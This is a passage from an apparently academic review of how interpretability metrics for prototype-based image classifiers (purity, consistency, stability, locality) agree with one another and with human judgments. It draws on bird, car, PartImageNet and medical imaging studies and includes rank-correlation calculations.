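The size of the patch limits these scores wherever the patch lands. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, points out that a box ρ times as large as the annotated region can't have an IoU above 1/ρ. A square 130-pixel patch centred exactly on a lesion of 50 by 50 pixels would therefore score only 0.15. Li, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Prototype Networks for Surgical Vision*, met the same problem with a version of purity for surgical video. They took the 5 percent of the image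 where a prototype responded most strongly and measured how much of it lay on the correct organ or instrument. A prototype for an instrument that fills 2 percent of the image can't score above 0.40, which may partly explain the low purity of their prototypes for graspers.

Qiu also tested how much of an overlap score comes from typical anatomy. Qiu moved each heatmap's predicted box without resizing it, for example to the centre of the X-ray. On one collection, two standard heatmap methods beat the best of these moved boxes for only two to four of seven findings. For an eighth, an enlarged heart, a box in a fixed position was always right. Three radiologists beat the moved boxes on four to seven findings, so it is possible to pass the test. The mammogram framework lacks this control, which would be easy to add.

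Even perfect overlap with the radiologists' annotations wouldn't show that the marked region produced the diagnosis. Qiu's method had better overlap than the two standard methods but agreed least with an experiment that covered parts of the image and measured the change in the classifier's output.

### When clinicians judge the prototypes

Annotations can also be wrong or incomplete. Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues (2025), in *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, asked two radiologists to check the boxes marking lesions in breast tomosynthesis scans, which combine X-rays from several angles into a 3D image. The radiologists found visible lesions that had no box. Many apparent false alarms from a lesion detector were unlabelled lesions, cysts, lymph nodes or other real findings. Counting these as correct raised one detector's precision from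 0.32 to 0.56. Under Pathak and colleagues' measures, a prototype that matched such a finding would count as irrelevant.

The same radiologists rated a ProtoPNet that Berti and colleagues had trained to tell benign from cancerous lesions. The radiologists used a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 or more was acceptable.

| What they rated | Radiologist 1, acceptable | Radiologist 2, acceptable | Mean rating |
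|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prototypes | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3.4 |
| Malignant prototypes | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.9 |
| Similarity of matched regions | 14 of 22 | 10 of 22 | 2.85 |
| Trust in the classification | 13 of 22 | 7 of 22 | 2.55 |

The malignant prototypes did worst, which is worrying in a system meant to find cancer. But in *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist who rated a ProtoPNet for mammograms accepted about 88 percent of the malignant prototypes and only 50 percent of the benign ones. With one or two raters and so few prototypes, neither result supports a general claim about which class is harder to represent. In Berti and colleagues' study, the second radiologist rated the benign prototypes slightly higher than the first did and everything else lower, so a different choice of expert could easily have changed the result.

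Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) ran a better controlled comparison in *ProtoSSL*, though on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. One network learned its prototypes from unlabelled recordings and then matched them to diagnoses, while the other learned them directly from the diagnoses. Seven final-year medical students judged both networks on the same 20 cases without knowing which was which, and both networks had diagnosed every case correctly.

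The students called 91.4 percent of the first network's prototypes good examples of the diagnosis, compared with 66.4 percent of the second's. They found 82.9 percent of the first network's matches convincing, compared with 67.9 percent of the second's. The p-value was 0.0156 for both questions, the lowest this test can give with seven people, so every student must have rated the first network higher on both. However, the second network was slightly more accurate on the full test set, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.900 against 0.881.

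Convincing prototypes can also do harm. In *Proto-Caps* (Gallée et al., 2025), six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules with the network's prediction alone, with scores for attributes such as roundness, or with both scores and prototypes. The radiologists said the explanations matched their own diagnostic criteria. The explanations made them more accurate when the network was right but more likely to misdiagnose when it was wrong.

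## Whether the metrics agree with one another

If two metrics measure the same quality, they should rank networks in roughly the same order. A researcher can check this by scoring several networks on both metrics and comparing the rankings. The scores themselves can't be compared directly, because 50 percent on one metric has no fixed relation to 50 percent on another.

Spearman's rank correlation, which FunnyBirds uses for rankings of bird parts, works for rankings of networks too. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The table ranks six networks by Huang and colleagues' results on CUB with a ResNet34 backbone:

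| Network | Consistency | Rank | Stability | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDFA-SA, full version | 70.6 | 1 | 72.1 | 1 | 0 |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 2 | 65.4 | 2 | 0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | 3 | 57.0 | 4 | 1 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 4 | 57.6 | 3 | 1 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 5 | 53.8 | 5 | 0 |
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 6 | 21.6 | 6 | 0 |

Only Deformable ProtoPNet and ProtoPool swap places, so the squared rank differences (d²) add up to 2 and

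ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(6 × 35) = 0.94.

Huang and colleagues don't report this figure. It and the other correlations between metrics below are new calculations from published scores.

Six networks are very few for testing whether two metrics agree. They can be ranked in 720 orders, and 87 of those have a correlation of at least 0.60 with any given ranking, so two unrelated metrics would reach 0.60 about 12 percent of the time. With seven networks, a correlation has to be above 0.78 or below -0.78 for the probability of getting one that strong by chance to be less than 5 percent.

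### Consistency, stability and accuracy on CUB

Huang and colleagues observe that, on each backbone, the more accurate networks generally have higher consistency and stability scores. The rank correlations for the same six networks bear this out:

| Backbone | Consistency and stability | Consistency and accuracy | Stability and accuracy | Consistency and stability, middle four networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
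| ResNet34 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| ResNet152 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| VGG19 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| DenseNet161 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Consistency and accuracy rank the networks in the same order on four of the five backbones. Agreement is weakest on VGG19, mainly because TesNet ranks second in consistency and accuracy but fifth in stability.

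Much of the agreement between consistency and stability comes from two networks. SDFA-SA ranks first and ProtoTree last on both scores with every backbone. Without them, the correlation drops to 0.40 on ResNet152 and −0.40 on VGG19, as the last column of the table shows. Four networks are too few for the −0.40 to be reliable, but the two rankings clearly match better at the extremes than in between.

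Consistency and stability also use the same boxes and keypoints, so a misplaced box can lower both scores. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent metrics.

### Whether accuracy can stand in for the other scores

Measuring consistency would be redundant if it always rose with accuracy. Huang and colleagues argue that the two are naturally linked in prototype networks, since a network that compares one bird's head with another bird's stomach will make mistakes. In their two experiments with ProtoPNet, species with a larger share of consistent prototypes had higher accuracy on average, and the consistency score rose during training.

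Both results fit the argument, but they also have more ordinary explanations. Some species may be easier, for instance because they usually sit in profile in good light, which would help a network both to classify them and to find their beaks. And most things about a network improve during training, so two measures rising together is weak evidence that one causes the other.

The link between consistency and accuracy is also less reliable when the network stays the same and the backbone changes. ProtoPNet's consistency score is highest with VGG19, at 31.6, but its accuracy with that backbone is tied for its lowest, at 78.0 percent. With ResNet34 it is less than half as consistent but slightly more accurate. Across the five backbones, the correlation for ProtoPNet is −0.56. For the other five networks it is positive, between 0.46 and 1.00.

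Accuracy can also rise without any change in the prototypes. When Huang and colleagues combined the outputs of five ProtoTrees, accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.2 percent, but consistency rose only from 16.4 to 16.8. This is expected because combining outputs doesn't change what any prototype matches. A stronger counterexample is the ProtoPNet that Zhu and colleagues trained on DINOv2 features, which classified 88 percent of birds correctly although only about 1 percent of its prototypes were consistent. Apparently, a good enough backbone can make a model accurate regardless of how consistent its prototypes are.

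On PartImageNet, accuracy and the part scores can move in opposite directions. PIP-Net and ProtoQuant both learn their prototypes without class labels and then train with labels. Pardyl and colleagues scored both networks at each stage, using a frozen DINOv2 backbone. They measured accuracy with a linear classifier trained on the prototype scores.

| Network | Accuracy | Foreground purity | Locality | Concept consistency | Impurity (lower is better) |
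|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net before labels | 76.9 | 68.5 | 30.5 | 10.2 | 0.376 |
| PIP-Net after labels | 87.5 | 59.3 | 25.2 | 6.4 | 0.437 |
| ProtoQuant before labels | 85.2 | 82.1 | 18.1 | 7.3 | 0.514 |
| ProtoQuant after labels | 87.8 | 71.7 | 13.1 | 4.8 | 0.513 |

On PartImageNet, training with labels made both networks more accurate but lowered purity by about ten points, along with locality and concept consistency. On CUB, keypoint purity rose from 37.3 to 47.0 percent for PIP-Net and from 24.6 to 25.2 percent for ProtoQuant. CUB's bird species often differ in a single part, so training with labels may make a network attend to parts. PartImageNet's classes look much less alike, and a network can probably classify many of them without distinguishing a head from a body.

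### Seven methods on PartImageNet

Pardyl and colleagues' PartImageNet table is the best available test of whether part measures agree, because one group scored every method on the same images. It includes seven methods that learn concepts without class labels. Three are sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's features using a few entries from a large dictionary. DisParQ, their own system, picks at most 16 of its 1,024 concepts for each image and assigns every location to exactly one of them.

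The numbers in brackets are ranks, with 1 as the best.

| Method | Foreground purity | Locality | Concept consistency | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant, before labels | 82.1 (1) | 18.1 (6) | 7.3 (6) | 0.514 (7) |
| DisParQ | 81.5 (2) | 36.4 (1) | 16.3 (1) | 0.385 (3) |
| PatchSAE | 76.2 (3) | 24.7 (3) | 4.4 (7) | 0.455 (4) |
| TopK SAE | 68.8 (4) | 20.6 (5) | 9.8 (4) | 0.462 (6) |
| PIP-Net, before labels | 68.5 (5) | 30.5 (2) | 10.2 (3) | 0.376 (1) |
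| MSAE | 59.0 (6) | 18.0 (7) | 8.1 (5) | 0.460 (5) |
| CFM | 54.7 (7) | 22.9 (4) | 12.4 (2) | 0.378 (2) |

ProtoQuant has the best purity and the worst impurity, which sounds like a contradiction. CFM is last on purity and second on both concept consistency and impurity. The rank correlations, with impurity reversed so that a high rank is always good, are:

| | Locality | Concept consistency | Low impurity |
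|---|---|---|---|
| **Foreground purity** | 0.18 | −0.29 | −0.50 |
| **Locality** | | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| **Concept consistency** | | | 0.61 |

The measures seem to fall into two groups. Locality, concept consistency and low impurity tend to go together. Foreground purity doesn't go with any of them, but it agrees closely with two other measures in the same study, NMI (0.93) and ARI (0.89).

The metrics probably disagree because they treat small concepts differently. Locality and concept consistency penalise a method for splitting one part into many concepts, while foreground purity, NMI and ARI don't. If five concepts share a bird's body equally, none can have an overlap above 0.2.

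Concept size could also explain why ProtoQuant ranks first on purity and last on impurity. Suppose a method has ten concepts. Two of them cover 90 of an object's 100 cells, and each has 95 percent of its area on one part. The other eight share the remaining ten cells, and each is split evenly between two parts. Purity is calculated over cells, so it is (85.5 + 5)/100, or about 91 percent. Impurity is averaged over concepts, so the eight small ones count as much individually as the two large ones, and the result is 0.59, worse than any method in the table. A user would see two clean regions in a typical image, even though most concepts in the dictionary mix parts.

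These results come from seven methods. None of the six correlations in the table exceeds 0.78 in absolute value, and leaving out a single method can change them greatly. Without DisParQ, the correlation between purity and concept consistency is −0.77, and without ProtoQuant it is 0.03. I would conclude only that neither should be inferred from the other, not that they are opposed. CFM also uses a different backbone from the other six, so its odd combination of ranks may be due more to its features than to the measures.

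Pardyl and colleagues also report keypoint purity on CUB for the same seven methods. These scores correlate at only 0.21 with foreground purity on PartImageNet but at 0.68 with concept consistency. The higher correlation makes sense because keypoint purity and concept consistency both measure whether a concept returns to the same part in different images, even though the names suggest that the two purity metrics would be more closely related.

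Even related measures can differ widely for the same network. PDiscoFormer, which is trained with labels and divides each image into a fixed set of parts, has a locality of 34.9, close to DisParQ's 36.4, but a concept consistency of 2.0, the lowest of all the methods. Its regions fit some part well in each image, but apparently not the same part from one image to the next.

### ProtoTree in two benchmarks

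Comparing metrics across papers is riskier. ProtoTree, for example, has the lowest consistency score with every backbone in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, but it is second best of four networks in Sacha and colleagues' test, which changes only the pixels outside the marked box. In that test, the score of ProtoTree's strongest prototype falls by 6.5 percent, compared with 3.4 percent for TesNet and 23.7 percent for ProtoPNet.

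The two groups' results don't establish that ProtoTree's prototypes shift between parts but depend on what is in the box, because each group trained its own ProtoTree and the two networks differ considerably. Both groups used ResNet34, and their versions of ProtoPNet, TesNet and ProtoPool differ in accuracy by less than 3 points, but their ProtoTrees are 12 points apart, at 70.1 percent for Huang and colleagues and 82.5 percent for Sacha and colleagues.

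But poor training probably isn't the whole reason for the low consistency score. Huang and colleagues also tested a ProtoTree on a ResNet50 backbone trained on photographs of plants and animals. Its accuracy was 82.2 percent, about the same as in the other benchmark, but its consistency score was still only 16.4. An accurate ProtoTree can evidently have inconsistent prototypes, but it is unknown whether this one would also have a small drop in score.

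Even Sacha and colleagues' own measures rank the four networks differently. The drop in the strongest prototype's score correlates at 0.80 with the number of rival prototypes that overtake it and at 0.00 with the loss of accuracy. Two rankings of only four networks would agree perfectly by chance one time in 24, so these correlations do little more than describe the table.

### Twenty-two metrics on the same networks

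Schlinge and colleagues avoided the problem of separate training by training ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net in one framework. They evaluated the networks with 22 metrics, 13 of them new. They also tested a ProtoPNet from which they had pruned prototypes that seemed to match background. They released the metrics and networks as an open-source library, QuanProto.

Every network had a ResNet50 backbone, a 7 by 7 grid and regions drawn by relevance propagation. The datasets were CUB, Stanford Cars and two collections of animal photographs, NICO and AWA2. NICO was split so that the backgrounds in training and testing differed. On AWA2, the networks had to predict 49 visible attributes, such as stripes, instead of a single class. Each result is an average over four training runs.

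The metrics cover five of the Co-12 properties:

| Property | How they tested it | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Counting prototypes and class weights | PIP-Net best on most counts |
| Contrastivity | Comparing where the strongest prototypes match and how far apart their features lie | PIP-Net clearly best |
| Continuity | Changing brightness, contrast and colour, and adding blur, noise and JPEG compression, all at once | PIP-Net best at keeping its locations and scores |
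| Covariate complexity (CUB only) | Measuring overlap with the bird, the background and the keypoints | Low part consistency for all; least background for ProtoPNet |
| Output-completeness (CUB only) | Adding mild noise outside the marked region | PIP-Net best, ProtoPNet second |

PIP-Net was also the most accurate network on all four datasets. At this level the metrics agree rather well, and Schlinge and colleagues call PIP-Net the most interpretable of the three. Their charts show most of the scores scaled either to a metric's fixed limits or to the highest value among the networks, so it is easier to see which network scored best than by how much.

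The agreement is weaker inside each group. These are some of the results for compactness on CUB:

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Prototypes active per image | Negative weights per positive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2 | 2,000 | 1,348 | 0.25 |
| ProtoPNet, pruned | 69.1 | 1,892 | 1,262 | 0.19 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3 | 205 | 168 | 0.54 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0 | 858 | 68 | 0.00 |

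ProtoPool has by far the fewest prototypes, but PIP-Net has the fewest active in one image. On NICO, however, PIP-Net has the most active prototypes, about 71, compared with about 16 for ProtoPNet and 3 for ProtoPool. The formula counts every prototype whose match is at least a tenth as strong as the best match, whether or not any class uses that prototype. This may be why PIP-Net's count is close to 70 on all four datasets. The count is therefore a poor guide to how much a user has to read.

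Two measures of attention to the background also disagree. ProtoPool's marked regions fall on the background more than ProtoPNet's, yet the difference between average activation on and off the bird is almost the same for every network. Schlinge and colleagues suspect this is because they keep only the top 5 percent of pixels, which all have similar values. If so, the second measure can't distinguish the networks under these settings, and its result isn't evidence that they are equal.

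Pruning, which was meant to fix the background problem, removed about 5 percent of ProtoPNet's prototypes on CUB, but the overlap measures hardly changed and accuracy fell by a point. Pruning made the ranking of prototypes a little steadier when the photographs changed, but the predicted classes were no steadier. Even two continuity metrics can therefore disagree about whether the same fix helped.

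### Low consistency for every network

Part consistency was low for all the networks. PIP-Net did slightly better than the others, but its score was far below the purity of 0.92 reported in its original paper. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that a prototype usually stands for several concepts across the test set, even when it looks coherent in one photograph.

Their consistency measure is a new formula, though, and it differs from Huang and colleagues' in ways that matter. For each prototype they count how often every annotated part falls inside the marked box, turn the counts into percentages l₁, l₂ and so on, and take the average:

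consistency = (1/|l|) Σ lⱼ.

Huang and colleagues check whether a prototype's largest rate for any part reaches 0.8. Averaging the rates over all parts can give a very different result. Suppose a prototype's box contains the beak in 18 of 20 photographs, the forehead in 6 and nothing else. Its largest rate is 0.9, so it passes Huang and colleagues' test, but its average over all 15 parts is (0.9 + 0.3)/15, or 0.08. A prototype whose box always contained the beak and no other part would average 0.07, while one whose box covered the whole bird would average close to 1.

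The description can be read in other ways. If the average included only the parts that a prototype ever touches, this one would get 60 percent. The code can't require the percentages to add up to 100, because every prototype would then get the same score with 15 parts, and PIP-Net scored highest. Under the first reading, good prototypes should get low scores, and PIP-Net's small lead could come from larger boxes. I would want to see the same networks scored with the original formula before accepting that their prototypes are as mixed as this result suggests.

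The sampling rule is also new. Schlinge and colleagues evaluate only the five prototypes that match each test photograph most strongly, because an explanation normally shows a user only a few. This seems better than counting every prototype in every photograph of its species, even where it matches almost nothing. But the rule gives most of the influence to prototypes that often reach the top five and ignores any that never do.

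They attribute the gap from PIP-Net's published purity to purity covering only ten images. The coarser grid probably contributes too. When Janusz and colleagues retrained PIP-Net with a 7 by 7 grid and a mostly frozen backbone, its purity also fell sharply, even though they kept the ten-image rule.

### Why the rankings differ

Some metrics disagree because they measure different qualities. A prototype that always marks the sky can be perfectly stable under noise but score poorly on purity, because it doesn't correspond to any part of the bird. Better measurements would not remove this disagreement, so users who care about both qualities need both scores.

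Some metrics also disagree because they use different photographs. A prototype for a woodpecker's red crown might be tested on 30 photographs of its species. It finds the crown in all 15 photographs of males but in only 5 of the 15 photographs of females, whose crowns aren't red. It is also among the top five prototypes in 10 photographs of other red-crowned birds, and it finds the crown in 8 of them.

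| Photographs used | Crown in the box | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best matches, all males | 10 of 10 | Purity of 1.00 |
| All of its own species | 20 of 30 | Rate of 0.67, so it fails the consistency test |
| Top five prototypes in the photograph (males and other birds) | 23 of 25 | Rate of 0.92 |

Every row uses the same prototype and boxes. Reporting only the first row would give a very different impression of the prototype than reporting only the second.

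The method used to draw the regions can change the networks' ranking as well as their scores, because a method can suit some networks better than others. In Xu-Darme and colleagues' test, relevance propagation moved most of ProtoTree's misplaced regions back onto the bird but made almost no difference to ProtoPNet. In Schlinge and colleagues' study, relevance propagation suited PIP-Net best, and they think its success depends on how cleanly the network separates its features.

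The choice of backbone can also change how methods rank. Among the four ResNet34 networks in Sacha and colleagues' test, ProtoPNet's top score drops the most, but with VGG16 it would rank ahead of ProtoPool and almost level with ProtoTree.

Even cropping the photographs can change which network scores better. *ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) used QuanProto to compare networks trained on photographs cropped to the bird with networks trained on whole photographs. With cropping, ProtoPNet had 0.16 negative class weights for every positive one and ProtoPool had 0.32, though ProtoPool's figure varied a lot between runs. Without cropping, ProtoPNet had 0.82 and ProtoPool 0.01. A researcher who wanted a network that relies on features that are present would therefore choose ProtoPNet with cropping and ProtoPool without it.

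Keeping the networks fixed and changing one thing at a time would separate these causes. Huang and colleagues came close to this with their three versions of the stability score on ResNet34. Replacing random noise with adversarial noise left the order of the six networks unchanged (ρ = 1.00), and judging by box overlap instead of keypoints swapped only one neighbouring pair (ρ = 0.94). In that test, the details of the formula had little effect on the ranking. Nobody has done the same for consistency and purity, where the choice of photographs would probably matter more.

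### Whether training for one score raises the others

Two metrics could agree across networks without being linked within any one network. It would be better evidence of a link if improving one score also improved the other, and a few studies allow this comparison.

The two additions in SDFA-SA are the clearest success, because each raised consistency, stability and accuracy on all five of Huang and colleagues' backbones. Each addition raised stability by 2 to 6 points, and score aggregation raised accuracy by about 0.5 to 1.5 points. The accuracy gains are more independent confirmation, because the consistency and stability scores share the same boxes and keypoints.

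Sacha and colleagues' alignment loss had more mixed effects. It penalises a prototype whose similarity map changes when everything outside the prototype's region goes black. The table shows ProtoPNet with and without this loss at a moderate weight of 1, and without random masking.

| Dataset and training | Change in box location | Drop in top score | Rivals that overtake it | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
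| CUB, original | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| CUB, with alignment loss | 22.0 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| Cars, original | 35.3 | 28.4 | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| Cars, with alignment loss | 24.3 | 2.1 | 12.4 | 10.2 |

On CUB, the drop in the top score shrank by almost three quarters, but the boxes moved nearly as far as before. On Stanford Cars, the drop almost disappeared, while the number of rival prototypes that overtook the strongest one nearly doubled. Measuring only the drop in the top score would have made these results look much better than they were. Making all the similarity scores more alike is one way to satisfy the loss. Each score would then change less, but a rival would need only a small gain to overtake the strongest prototype.

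Adding random masking brought the other measures down as well, so the conflict isn't inevitable. With masking at the same weight, the number of rivals on Cars fell to 3.0 and the loss of accuracy to 2.8 points. Masking seems to train the network to resist changes in a way that the alignment loss alone does not.

PIP-Net helps test whether robustness brings consistency. Its training rewards giving the same prototype to two altered versions of a patch, and, as expected, it had the best robustness in Schlinge and colleagues' study. Its part consistency was only slightly above that of the other networks. The two versions of a patch always show the same bird, so the training never requires the network to give the wings of two different birds the same prototype. The study's odd consistency formula makes this result hard to trust. Scoring Sacha and colleagues' retrained ProtoPNets with the original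 formula would test the same idea, and CUB already has the keypoints for it.

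## Whether the metrics agree with people

Most of the metrics rest on assumptions about people, such as that a prototype with high purity will look like one thing to a person, or that an explanation with high correctness will help a person understand the model. Testing these assumptions requires human participants, and the results depend on what researchers ask the participants to do.

### Three tasks for people

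The simplest task is to look at a prototype's best-matching patches and say whether they all show the same thing. A harder task is to find the prototype in a new photograph. The hardest is to use the explanation to judge the model's decision, for instance by deciding whether the prediction is right.

A prototype can do well on one task and fail the next. Suppose its ten best matches are all red woodpecker crowns, so everyone calls it coherent. In a new photograph, the network matches it with a red berry, and people who look for a crown pick the wrong region. Another prototype might be easy to find every time but add too little to the class score to help anyone predict the answer.

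| Task | Closest metrics | What the metrics leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the prototype looks coherent | Purity, low impurity, the C² score | Whether people notice the likeness |
| Find it in a new photograph | Consistency score, concept consistency | Whether people can tell it from the other regions on offer |
| Judge the model's decision | Deletion and preservation checks, spatial misalignment, the share of the score on display | Whether people notice a mistake |

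The metrics in the last row least resemble the task they would replace. They measure whether an explanation matches the model, but a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction can still persuade people that the prediction is right.

### Looking and finding in the DisParQ study

Pardyl and colleagues tested the first two tasks with three methods, DisParQ, PIP-Net and CFM, which they had also scored on several metrics. They recruited 120 native English speakers online. Each person answered 21 questions about coherence and 21 about finding, with seven prototypes from each method in each set. The photographs came from CUB, Stanford Cars and PartImageNet. Participants didn't know which method had produced which prototype.

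For coherence, participants rated from 1 to 5 how clearly a prototype's best-matching patches all showed the same visual feature. For finding, they saw the patches beside a new photograph with four lettered regions, all marked by the same method, and chose one region or "None of the above". The correct answer was the region where the method had located the prototype.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with CUB purity for comparison. Guessing among the four regions would give 25 percent.

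| | DisParQ | PIP-Net | CFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct region, all photographs | 69.0 | 60.1 | 51.5 |
| Correct region, CUB | 65.0 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| Correct region, Stanford Cars | 72.9 | 63.6 | 56.7 |
| Correct region, PartImageNet | 69.3 | 53.2 | 48.6 |
| Purity, CUB | 54.5 | 37.3 or 47.0 | 16.1 |

(The paper's main text gives CFM's total as 53 percent, but the figures for the three datasets fit 51.5 better.)

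PIP-Net has two purity scores because Pardyl and colleagues evaluated it before and after training with class labels. They don't specify which version participants saw. They chose prototypes that were important for a prediction, which might suggest the later version, but a separate classifier could also have supplied the predictions. Neither version is the original PIP-Net, which had a purity of 0.92.

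Purity ranks the three methods in the same order as the finding task, whichever version of PIP-Net the study used. This is weak evidence, because three methods have only six possible orders and an unrelated metric would match by chance one time in six. The sizes of the gaps don't match well. On CUB, DisParQ's purity is at least 7.5 points higher than PIP-Net's, but people found its prototypes only 1.4 points more often, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did rate its CUB prototypes as significantly more coherent than PIP-Net's.

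More surprisingly, people chose the right region half the time for CFM, even though its purity on CUB is only 16.1 percent. One likely reason is that participants saw only prototypes that ranked among the four most important for some prediction, while purity averages over every concept that is active in at least one image. Rare and messy concepts lower the purity score but would seldom appear in the survey. People can also find a prototype by its colour or texture, which purity doesn't measure.

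On PartImageNet, participants gave all three methods similarly low ratings for coherence, although the methods' foreground purity ranges from 54.7 percent for CFM to 81.5 percent for DisParQ. Pardyl and colleagues suggest that consistent parts are harder to judge on such varied images. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because it asked about the same visual feature rather than the same part. A prototype that marks the legs of dogs, lizards and birds is consistent according to the part masks, but a participant could reasonably say that its patches look nothing alike.

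The same people still found DisParQ's PartImageNet prototypes 69 percent of the time, 16 percentage points more than PIP-Net's. Coherence ratings are therefore a poor substitute for the finding task, even though both use human participants.

### A metric modelled on the finding task

Pardyl and colleagues also built an automatic test that resembles the finding task more closely than purity does. They describe each annotated part of an image by the concepts that cover it, such as 80 percent concept 12 and 20 percent concept 40. They then search all other images for the region with the most similar description. The score is the share of searches whose top result is the same kind of part.

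| | DisParQ | PIP-Net, before or after labels | CFM | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PartImageNet | 79.7 | 66.6 or 65.4 | 31.6 | 4.6 |
| CUB | 36.8 | 29.8 or 32.3 | 8.9 | 7.1 |

The order again matches the human results. But CFM scores barely above a random ranking on CUB, where people found half of its prototypes. The automatic test requires a concept to appear consistently on a labelled part, while people only had to agree with the method about where the concept was. A prototype for blue feathers could therefore fail the automatic test and pass the human one.

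The human test may also have been easier for some methods than for others, because the wrong answers came from the same method as the right one. CFM's regions can overlap, and two lettered regions that cover much of the same wing would be hard to tell apart. DisParQ's regions can't overlap, so some of its lead could come from more distinct answer choices rather than better prototypes.

Another limit is that each kind of question used only about 21 prototypes from each method, or seven per dataset on average. The significance tests show that other people would probably answer the same questions similarly, but not that other prototypes would do as well.

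Suppose the share of correct answers has a standard deviation of 25 points across one method's prototypes. An average over seven prototypes would then have a standard error of 25/√7, or 9.4 points, and the difference between two methods would have a standard error of about 13 points. Even the 16-point gap on PartImageNet could then easily come from the choice of prototypes, although using the same images for all three methods probably reduced this error somewhat.

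### Whether splits that raise purity also look better

Comparing methods can't show whether improving a metric makes prototypes clearer to people. The YoursProtoP study by Michalski and colleagues comes closer to showing this, because people judged prototypes before and after a change. On CUB, automatically splitting ten mixed PIP-Net prototypes raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90.

The user study had 54 participants, 18 for each of three datasets. Participants first decided whether a prototype was inconsistent. If so, they sorted its patches into concept A, concept B or something else, and the software split the prototype accordingly. They then judged whether the two new prototypes were more consistent than the old one.

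| | Birds (CUB) | Cars | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes that participants called inconsistent | 91.7% | 86.1% | 70.6% |
| Splits that they called more consistent | 88.3% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
| Agreement between participants on the sorting | 89% | 87% | 50% |
| Agreement between participants and the algorithm | 92% | 78% | 54% |

For bird prototypes, purity and human judgement both improved. The purity gain came from splits based on the algorithm's sorting, while participants judged splits based on their own sorting. The two sortings had 92 percent agreement, so the splits were probably similar.

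Purity rose by only 0.06, or about half a patch in every ten, yet participants saw an improvement in almost nine out of ten splits. Purity may therefore leave out much of what people noticed, such as differences in colour between patches of the same part.

The ratings could also be too generous, because participants had just spent several minutes sorting the patches and knew which prototypes were new. The results for cats and dogs make this a serious concern, since participants agreed on only half of the sorting there but still called 80 percent of the splits an improvement. Perhaps each participant wanted something different and got it, which is the purpose of YoursProtoP, or perhaps they would have approved of almost any split. Showing some participants a random split would have helped distinguish these explanations.

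### Judging the model's decision

*HIVE* (2021) tested explanations from ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, BagNet and Grad-CAM with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations led people to trust even wrong predictions, and were not distinct enough for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

This seems to fit the metrics for the two prototype networks. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree had the lowest consistency scores in the CUB benchmark by Huang and colleagues, so it would not be surprising if people learned little from their prototypes.

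The finding in *HIVE* also covers BagNet, which had the best overall score in the original FunnyBirds tests, and Grad-CAM, which did well there with one of its networks. Those tests used cartoon birds and separately trained networks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a method can do well on tests of faithfulness without helping people catch errors. Similarly, explanations from Proto-Caps made the radiologists who used them more likely to misdiagnose a nodule when the network was wrong.

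Networks' similarity scores also differ from people's judgments of what looks alike. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce an example from *HIVE* in which a ProtoTree gives scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to pairs of patches that may look quite different to a person. The check of ProtoPNet on cartoon birds suggests a similar mismatch, since only about half of its marked patches touched a part shown in the prototype's picture.

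*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of these tests. It objects that *HIVE* asks for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which people rate very differently, and that it treats every piece of an explanation as understandable by itself, when some pieces are not. *HIVE* also sorts the prototypes by class and hides how strongly each one matched, although many of these networks do not reach a decision that way.

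The last objection matters most for judging a prediction. If a "woodpecker head" prototype matches at 3.9 and a "sparrow head" prototype at 1.1, a person who sees only the pictures misses the main reason for the answer. Some of the poor performance could therefore come from leaving the scores out of the display. But showing them could also do harm, because a person who saw 0.993 beside two patches that look nothing alike might trust the number over their own judgment.

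The criticism of fine-grained ratings also applies to the coherence questions in the DisParQ study, which used a five-point scale. It applies much less to the finding questions, where each answer is right or wrong.

An automatic check could at least show whether an explanation contains the information people need to spot the network's errors. A researcher could give a simple classifier the numbers on display, such as the similarity scores and the share of the class score that they explain, and train it to predict whether the network is right. If the classifier did no better than chance on new images, people would be unlikely to spot errors from those numbers. They might still spot them from the pictures or their own knowledge of birds, so the check couldn't replace a human test.

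### ProDG and another kind of purity

*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz et al., 2026) uses an image generator to draw what the channels of a trained classifier respond to, and these pictures serve as the prototypes. In one part of the user study, participants chose which of two explanations better matched a photograph. One explanation started from the classes that activated the classifier most strongly and the other from random classes. On ImageNet, participants chose correctly 73 percent of the time with ProDG, 57 percent with an earlier method called EPIC, and 59 percent with InfoDisent.

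This paper also uses a measure called purity, which divides the activation of one channel at a location by the length of the vector of all channels there, so it is high when a single channel dominates. This measure is unrelated to parts, since a channel could dominate everywhere and still respond to a mixture of heads and wings. Borycki and colleagues train ProDG to raise this purity but don't report it for the other two methods, so these results don't show whether it predicts the human scores.

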